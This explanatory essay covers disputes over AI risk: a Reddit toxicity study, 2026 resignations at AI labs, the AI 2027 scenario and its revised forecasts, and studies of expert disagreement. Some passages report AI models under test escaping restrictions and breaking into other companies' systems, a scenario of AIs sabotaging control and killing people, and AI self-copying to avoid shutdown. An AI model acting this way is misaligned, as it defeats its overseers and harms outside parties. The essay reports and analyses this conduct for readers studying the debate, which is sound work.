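Among present-harms critics, calling an AI system powerful can count as a fault. Ahmed tells Overthink that Timnit Gebru would accuse people who want to stop AI of spreading hype, because they say the systems are powerful. Ahmed connects this with what the computer scientist Deb Raji calls the fallacy of functionality, the assumption that a product does what its makers claim. The fallacy is real, as hospitals found with the sepsis tool that missed most cases. But people who guard against it can come to treat any report that a system works as advertising for the company, which makes it safer to report only failures.

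Samuel Bowman, a language researcher who later joined Anthropic, described something similar in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that researchers reacting against hype had begun to make false claims about what language systems could not do. They kept citing a 2017 result, in which irrelevant sentences fooled question-answering systems, as if it applied to newer models that the study had not covered. This is good evidence of a habit but weaker evidence of pressure, since haste or copying an old citation could also explain the habit.

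People may also feel pressure that isn't there. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed specialists in language processing and asked them to guess one another's answers. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but their average guess was 47%. A sceptic in that field could have felt surrounded by believers despite being in a large majority.

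Well-documented cases of sceptics punishing a colleague for admitting that AI had improved are hard to find. The best-known penalty was against a critic, Gebru, who lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. That penalty came from an employer with products to protect, so it is weak evidence of how sceptics treat one another.

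### How people fight about AI on Reddit

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines posts from 25 subreddits, which are public communities on Reddit. Twenty-one of them exist to oppose AI, support it or argue about it, and the other four discuss AI in general. The team collected 931,640 posts made between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, removed deleted and very short ones, and had a language model label the remaining 335,647. A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave.

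| Type of community | Share of posts that are toxic | Most common target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | Anti-AI people (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | Pro-AI people (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General AI | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Across the 21 communities devoted to the fight over AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, nearly seven times the general rate. The pro-AI side appears more toxic than the anti-AI side, but the difference is not statistically significant when each subreddit counts as one observation. People in the general communities mostly insult the technology and the companies, while those in the devoted communities insult each other, as one would expect if opinions about AI had become markers of group identity.

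On 766 posts that people had also labelled, about a quarter of the posts the model labelled toxic were ones people had judged non-toxic, and the model missed about a fifth of the posts people had labelled toxic. These errors partly cancel out and are far too small to explain the gap. Selection is a bigger concern, because a community founded to fight about AI will contain a lot of fighting. The 30% figure therefore can't be applied to everyone who has an opinion on AI.

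Most of this fight is about the present rather than the future. Its communities have names like r/DefendingAIArt, r/ArtistHate and r/aislop, and much of the quarrel concerns AI-generated pictures and whether people should use AI now. The subreddit r/singularity, where people discuss superintelligence and the transformation of the world, is in the calmer comparison group and supplied about 11% of that group's analysed posts. The anti-AI group includes r/AIDangers, but that subreddit contributed less than 4% of the posts on that side. Disputes over who gets paid for drawings seem to produce more abuse than disputes over whether humanity survives. If confident claims about the future were what made people hostile, one would expect more hostility in r/singularity's group.

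The figures over time also offer little evidence that the two sides are steadily driving each other to extremes. The toxic share in the devoted communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and then stayed roughly level. When OpenAI released a popular image generator in March 2025, more people joined in and the number of posts rose by 141%, but the toxic share barely moved.

Both sides exclude outsiders. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. In 2026 a user of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI ones. Such bans are based on a person's group rather than what they have said, so they are a small but clear example of people losing standing for being on the wrong side.

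### Loyalty and dissent in 2026

Events at the AI companies in autumn 2026 tested loyalty when much more was at stake. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. According to Duncan, he gave up equity that would have vested two months later.

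Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He disagreed with Coxon about whether to go on working. Hubinger wrote this and kept his job, so employees can evidently express great fear in public, but concern about catastrophe is close to Anthropic's official view. To learn whether the company tolerates dissent from that view, one would have to see how colleagues treated a safety researcher who announced that the danger was negligible.

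Opponents doubted that Coxon had acted alone. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reports that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that risk-concerned accounts had spread Coxon's post in its first few minutes, and that their funding networks overlapped with Anthropic's investors. The overlap is real, but people who agree with a post, and who may well know its author, are the most likely to share it early, whether or not anyone organised them. If the accusers can't say what an unorganised warning would have looked like, their theory, like a prophecy, can't be tested against evidence.

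Coxon said that he spoke out partly because of a breach in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped their restrictions and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. People outside the quarrel took the same events more calmly. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who considers such cases security incidents and thinks better security practices may be a more achievable place to start. He admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Each profession seems to have seen the kind of problem it already knew how to describe. Anthropic changed its account of its own incidents to a less flattering one. In July it blamed three break-ins by its models more on operations than on alignment, but after finding a fourth, it stressed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning.

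David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and left after three and a half years, saying that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that a company that learns by trial and error is guaranteed to fail periodically, and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. His argument doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. It had recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Without the details, an outsider can't tell whether dismissals like these are penalties for dissent or ordinary enforcement of confidentiality.

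Resignations are also a skewed sample. Someone who leaves a laboratory in fear of extinction makes headlines around the world, while someone who leaves because the danger seems overblown or the work dull probably changes jobs without any publicity. Public departures therefore show that some insiders were willing to make sacrifices for their beliefs, but not what the typical insider believes.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged other worried employees to follow, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The case for this is reasonable, since the companies need skilled staff and might slow down without them. But it would also sort people by belief, and Yudkowsky's warning about groups that lose their doubters would then apply both inside and outside the companies. The companies would lose their most worried researchers, and the groups those researchers joined would hear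 less from people who think the work can be done safely.

The risk-concerned did not unite behind Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to their community. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published another statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that more than a thousand people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists. Someone's camp would have been a poor guide to whether they signed. But it is much easier to agree about a company than about the future. A safety researcher could sign because Anthropic had not stopped building, and an accelerationist because it kept asking for regulation,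 without either of them changing their forecasts.

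## How the AI 2027 scenario came to be read as a fixed date

AI 2027, published by five people on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. None of the five gave AGI as much as a 50% chance of arriving by then at the time, but many readers took the year as a firm prediction. Nine months later, newspapers reported that the lead author had backed away from it.

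### The story and the people who wrote it

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a company called OpenBrain whose AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. China steals the company's best model early in 2027. By the end of the year the AIs have improved one another until they far surpass people, and there are signs that they are sabotaging efforts to control them. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain races on, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down for a few months and people keep control, though only a small group holds much power.

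Kokotajlo led the project. His 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, anticipated export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in 2024. Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group, also worked on the scenario full-time. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled the forecasts of computing power and security. The team ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

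The fifth author was the blogger Scott Alexander, who spent far less time on the project but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says this probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success. He also says the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%.

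### What the models contributed

One of the website's technical appendices, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimates when AI will master a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work.

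The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the results. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company the team had invited to contribute, gives the adjusted medians in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*. Lifland's median was 2030, with a range from 2026 to after 2050. The median was 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, who built the models with Lifland, and 2033 for FutureSearch. For AGI, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

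The year in the title came from Kokotajlo's median forecast, not from these models. His median was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, and the first version of the story used that year. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's modelling. The team considered moving the story back a year too, but that would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines appendix was mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. In *Introducing AI 2027*, published on launch day, Alexander (2025) wrote that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change".

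### The most likely year and the middle year

The most likely single year is called the mode. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can be years apart, as in this invented forecast for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 15% | 38% |
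| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| Later | 44% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027, which is the mode. But the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, which is the median. Forecasts of AGI often have this lopsided shape because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive many decades from now.

The example also shows how two seemingly contradictory statements in Alexander's post can both be true. He calls 2027 the lead author's most likely year, but suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would go more slowly about four times in five. In the invented forecast, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but it arrives later in 77% of cases.

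Choosing the mode was defensible because a step-by-step story naturally leaves out most of the delays that nobody can foresee, while a forecaster allows for them when estimating the median. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum still found the choice odd, or even slightly disingenuous. Lifland replied that any reasonably plausible year would do if the authors were open about it. They were, but the main page explained the choice only in a footnote until they added a note to the text in November 2025.

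### How it reached a million people

The team reported that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and that 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. A YouTube video about the scenario, made by someone outside the team, later drew millions of views. The US vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview. The attention was roughly at the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected. The AI Futures Project later wrote that its format, a story on a small website with charts and expandable notes, had worked "way better than we expected".

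Lifland thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. However, a story has to put each event in a particular month. It's hard to explain within the story that a theft in early 2027 has only a small chance of happening, so the uncertainty ends up in the notes.

The harshest detailed critique of the scenario came from a computational physicist, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2025. The physicist thought the scenario succeeded because a gripping story drew people in and rigorous-looking modelling persuaded them to take it seriously, but considered the modelling too weak to justify their trust.

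One of the critic's targets was a curve on which each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. However many doublings there are, these times never add up to more than 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months. AI on this curve would therefore handle infinitely long tasks in under four years, whether it started with tasks of 15 minutes or of a nanosecond. The forecasters gave this kind of curve a probability of a little under half. The critic then drew six curves that arguably fitted the data, on which the superhuman coder arrived anywhere from less than a year away to never. A graph that the team had shared on social media turned out not to come from the model.

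Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, dropped one argument and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they stood by their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and considered their model the "least bad" available. Lifland expected acceleration because someone who can manage a hundred-year project probably needs few new skills for a thousand-year one.

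The critic was at least partly right that the scenario borrowed authority from the research behind it. Lifland conceded that the team had sometimes cited the length of the research as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He had also hesitated to add a prominent warning about how many inputs were guesses, because people outside the rationalist community might then dismiss the forecast as useless. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. But the models did influence the team's thinking, and Kokotajlo had adopted a less dramatic view because of them.

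### The retreat that newspapers reported

On 31 December 2025 the team released a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that improvements to the modelling had made the median forecast for full coding automation roughly three to five years later. News stories followed within days. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" and that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034, though it also mentioned that 2027 had only been a "most likely" guess. Inc reported in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, but humanity does not end that year in the scenario.

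The AI Futures Project responded on 27 January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which explains that several outlets had compared the old mode with the new model's result with every input set to its median. In the invented forecast above, someone who compared the mode with the median would report a three-year delay even though nothing had changed. The outlets had also mistaken Lifland's settings, which the website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's opinion.

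Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but reporting a move from 2027 to 2034 made Kokotajlo's change look nearly three times as large as it was. The team accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

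The mistake persisted after it had been corrected. As late as October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years are wrong, and by October his forecasts had been moving earlier for months.

### What the title contributed

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's name was one reason people focused on timelines more than the team had expected. Some readers fixed on 2027 exactly. He thinks the effect was partly good, because many people came to believe that AGI *could* arrive soon, as the authors intended.

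The title "AI 2027" explains why people remember 2027 rather than 2028 or 2031. It explains less well why they treated a possibility as a fixed date, since the story's monthly chapters would have encouraged that under any title. It does not explain the 2034 date in newspapers, which came from the new model's website. A vaguer title might have prevented some of the confusion but would probably have attracted fewer readers, though nobody has tested either guess.

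One forum reader warned that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will miss the point of the exercise and conclude that the AI 2027 forecasters are always wrong.

### Revisions in both directions

The team's published record of its members' forecasts goes back years before the scenario. The AGI medians in this table come from the AI Futures Project, except for the last row, which applies the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues announced in April 2026.

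| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April update brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's task lengths were doubling about every four months, faster than the two forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by a new Anthropic model that he lowered the task length he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. That change was a judgement about what the measurements meant, so readers can't check it as they can the doubling time.

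In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in their first grading in February. They counted some clear misses, such as a Chinese national AI drive that had not happened and public concern about AI that had not risen as predicted. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of forecasting automated coding gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. However, all three used his own guesses as inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased.

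By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues had used METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration to calculate that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate was also the main reason they all came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

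The jump is hard to interpret. In the February grading, the team had put AI's contribution to the pace of research at only 17% of the predicted level, making it one of the scenario's worst predictions. Progress has sped up, but the measure is probably also a poor one, since it went from far behind the prediction to well ahead of it within a year. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

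This time the press coverage was more careful. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for Defense One that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the team's update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought much of the sudden revision came from people catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

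### Authors, followers and detractors

The authors show few signs of dogmatism. They graded their own predictions and, three times in 2025, publicly moved their dates later, away from the conclusion that had made them famous. They printed FutureSearch's later forecast beside their own and paid a hostile critic. As *Broad Timelines* points out, Kokotajlo is known as a leader of the camp that expects AGI soon, yet he spreads his own probability over many years.

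For most of the time since the scenario was published, the end of 2027 would have been a weak test, because a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance loses little credibility when it doesn't happen. The November forecast is bolder, so its failure would count much more against its authors. There is also a hint of group influence. Lifland attributes his mid-2024 move from 2038 to 2035 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views, reasoning that the field attracts those who expect AGI soon. He deserves credit for reporting this plainly, but time with colleagues is not evidence about AI unless they also gave him new arguments.

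The evidence about followers is thinner and more mixed. *Checking in on AI-2027* treats the scenario much like a timetable. It says that reality in autumn 2025 was only about a month behind and calls the early predictions "substantially vindicated", a much kinder verdict than the scenario's authors reached. After the February grading, one supporter wrote to the AI Futures Project that he would have guessed 75–80%, while a doubter expected reality to fall further behind every year as the technology matured. Each interpreted the 65% figure to fit an existing view. A LessWrong reader who disliked the modelling said the forecast had at least been good propaganda, and another objected that a worthy cause doesn't excuse misleading people. That exchange, like the physicist's critique, appeared on the forums where the scenario's supporters gather, and the critic does not seem to have lost standing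 there.

Detractors vary just as much. Gary Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction" and dismissed several of its conclusions as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to the Irish Examiner. The first description is accurate, since the scenario is a story, but in neither remark does he name an observation that would change his mind. People who treated the move to later dates as a confession and then ignored the move back show the second sign, a failure to revise. The physicist did much better, naming specific errors and correcting one in the critique itself. But the physicist declined to offer an alternative forecast, saying it would also be shaky, so no one can grade the critique against a date.

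## Why experts disagree, and whether debate moves them

The debate over AI 2027 took place in public, where people have reputations to defend. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, arranged a debate under more favourable conditions, paying people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe to spend eight weeks working out why. They came to understand one another fairly well, but their forecasts hardly changed, so ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation of the disagreement. The remaining explanations are loyalty to a group, different starting assumptions, and evidence too weak to change anyone's mind.

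### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had run a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups worked together and had an incentive to persuade each other, but neither succeeded. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before.

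For the follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited fewer people and asked each of them to do more. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators stepped in when the discussion became combative.

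In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a study published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, the median sceptic put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The term meant extinction, or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts after reconsidering, and four lowered them. Their mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose.

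Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups listed much the same ones. But the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and the sceptics received extra reading and question sessions with specialists. Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder, paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved experts for the concerned side. The study is therefore better evidence that sceptics can hear the case for catastrophe at length without accepting it than that concerned people can do the same with the case against.

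These sceptics also expect AI to become highly capable, unlike people who think it won't matter much. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

In other fields, debates of this kind seldom lead people to switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Many had come to see that each theory held under different conditions. That is a respectable outcome in psychology, where both theories can be partly right, but it is harder to reach when the question is whether humanity will survive.

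### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their beliefs. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. Nearly all of these questions would have an answer by 2030.

A good crux for one person is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change that person's forecast. In the study's example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Alice will raise the chance of catastrophe to 28% if AI does so and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible forecasts have to average out to the present one: 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. A question scores badly if only a very unlikely answer would change Alice's forecast much, because Alice can expect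 to learn little from it.

For two people, the score measures how much closer they can expect their views to be once they know the answer. The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The study illustrates the score with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

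| | Blake's risk of catastrophe | Yael's risk of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, roughly one point less than before. They score the gap on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, learning the answer would close an expected 5.35% of the gap.

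The gap shrinks because evaluators are more likely to find nothing, and Yael would then worry less. If they did find these abilities, Blake's estimate would barely change and Yael's would move further from it. Others would react differently to such a finding. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but thought the finding only 1% likely. Some concerned participants would be *less* worried, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

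The question has become less hypothetical since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, although a break-in is not the same as surviving unaided and resisting shutdown.

A low forecast also limits how much a sceptic can expect to raise it. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later reach 1%, because that possibility alone would put their current forecast above 0.1%. So a sceptic who says almost nothing before 2030 would change their forecast much may just be being consistent.

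Several popular talking points were useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would change their forecast of catastrophe on learning whether the US economy grew by 4% a year, whether AI became a partisan issue, or whether the government required testing before release. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the median sceptic's figures were 0.12% and 0.10%. AI has since settled famous open problems, but judging by these forecasts, that should have brought the groups hardly any closer.

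People are not very good at predicting how they will react, so all these scores are rough. With about ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters with rising death tolls would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. With about an hour, the median answer was that such disasters would lower it to 17%. Concerned participants also expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some of them lowered their forecasts that same spring because of the political response to GPT-4.

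### Whose change of mind would count

Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned participants' was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk. If the researchers did say so, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question would not change theirs.

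One possible explanation is conformity. People may defer to their peers to keep their respect, in which case their forecasts partly reflect group membership. The other is shared information. If people whose reasoning a forecaster trusts have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would convince the forecaster too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but their study couldn't separate the two.

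Shared information explains why people would follow their own side. It explains why they would ignore the other side only if they also distrust how that side reasons, and many evidently did. One sceptic said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me". This resembles O'Connor and Weatherall's model, in which distrust alone can split a group permanently. A follow-up experiment could show participants their peers' reasons as well as their new forecasts. If the reasons were bad, people who wanted information would keep their own forecasts, whereas conformists would still follow their peers.

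### Two ways to reach a number

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance. But the concerned participants expected most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

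Besides disagreeing about speed, the two groups began from opposite ideas of what needs explaining. The sceptics thought a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned thought a long chain of things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something much more intelligent. One participant called these ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

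Some invented numbers show how much this choice matters. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the probability of survival is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the probability of catastrophe is about 67%. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, but the two estimates differ by a factor of about 280. To resolve the disagreement, the two sides would have to agree on which list of steps describes the world, and they can't determine that from benchmark scores.

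The two groups also disagreed about evidence in general. The concerned were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they worried about it. Participants on both sides acknowledged that both habits have sometimes served people badly.

### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Another explanation is that sceptical experts haven't studied the problem. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also invited PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 10% responded, giving 111 participants. Roughly two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI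 safety. The safety group's published averages appear to come from only seven people, since all nine are exact sevenths.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two loose clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlap a good deal. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

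Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that AIs with almost any goal would seek resources. Those who knew less tended to worry less. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

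Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Causation could easily run the other way, since people who find the idea of AI catastrophe silly have little reason to read about it, while those who find it frightening may make a career of studying it. The link is also weaker than Field's conclusion implies. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

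The survey included a small experiment on whether reading warnings changes people's views. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary magazine article about AI, and then rated the statements again. The warnings had no clear effect. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The passages also took only a few minutes to read, so the experiment is a poor test of how knowing a field affects someone's views.

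The 2023 debate is better evidence on this point. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, learned to state the case for concern, and still put the risk near 0.1%. Unfamiliarity may explain why some machine-learning researchers dismiss the risk, but it can't explain why these sceptics did. The same argument can be turned against worried experts. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less than the others about technical topics such as Markov random fields, so a sceptic could just as well claim that they worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

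### What podcast guests disagree about

For the third study, *Why They Disagree* (last revised in September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong analysed what guests had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026, instead of recruiting volunteers. Two language models independently broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third compared their work with the source and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value. They also supplied unstated premises for the 76% of conclusions that needed them.

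The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, about 9,200 pairs, to find where they disagreed. In a typical comparison, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside it. Yampolskiy thinks that no one can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

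The models counted a disagreement as a "root" if it would remain after the others were settled. The table compares these root disagreements about existential risk with what the speakers discussed.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

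About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causal beliefs or forecasts. The speakers talked a great deal about current facts but mostly agreed on them, and they rarely disagreed about values. On AI companions, however, only 26% of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk, and more of the dispute seemed to be about what counts as a real relationship. That part of the study is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the method can find disagreements about values when they exist.

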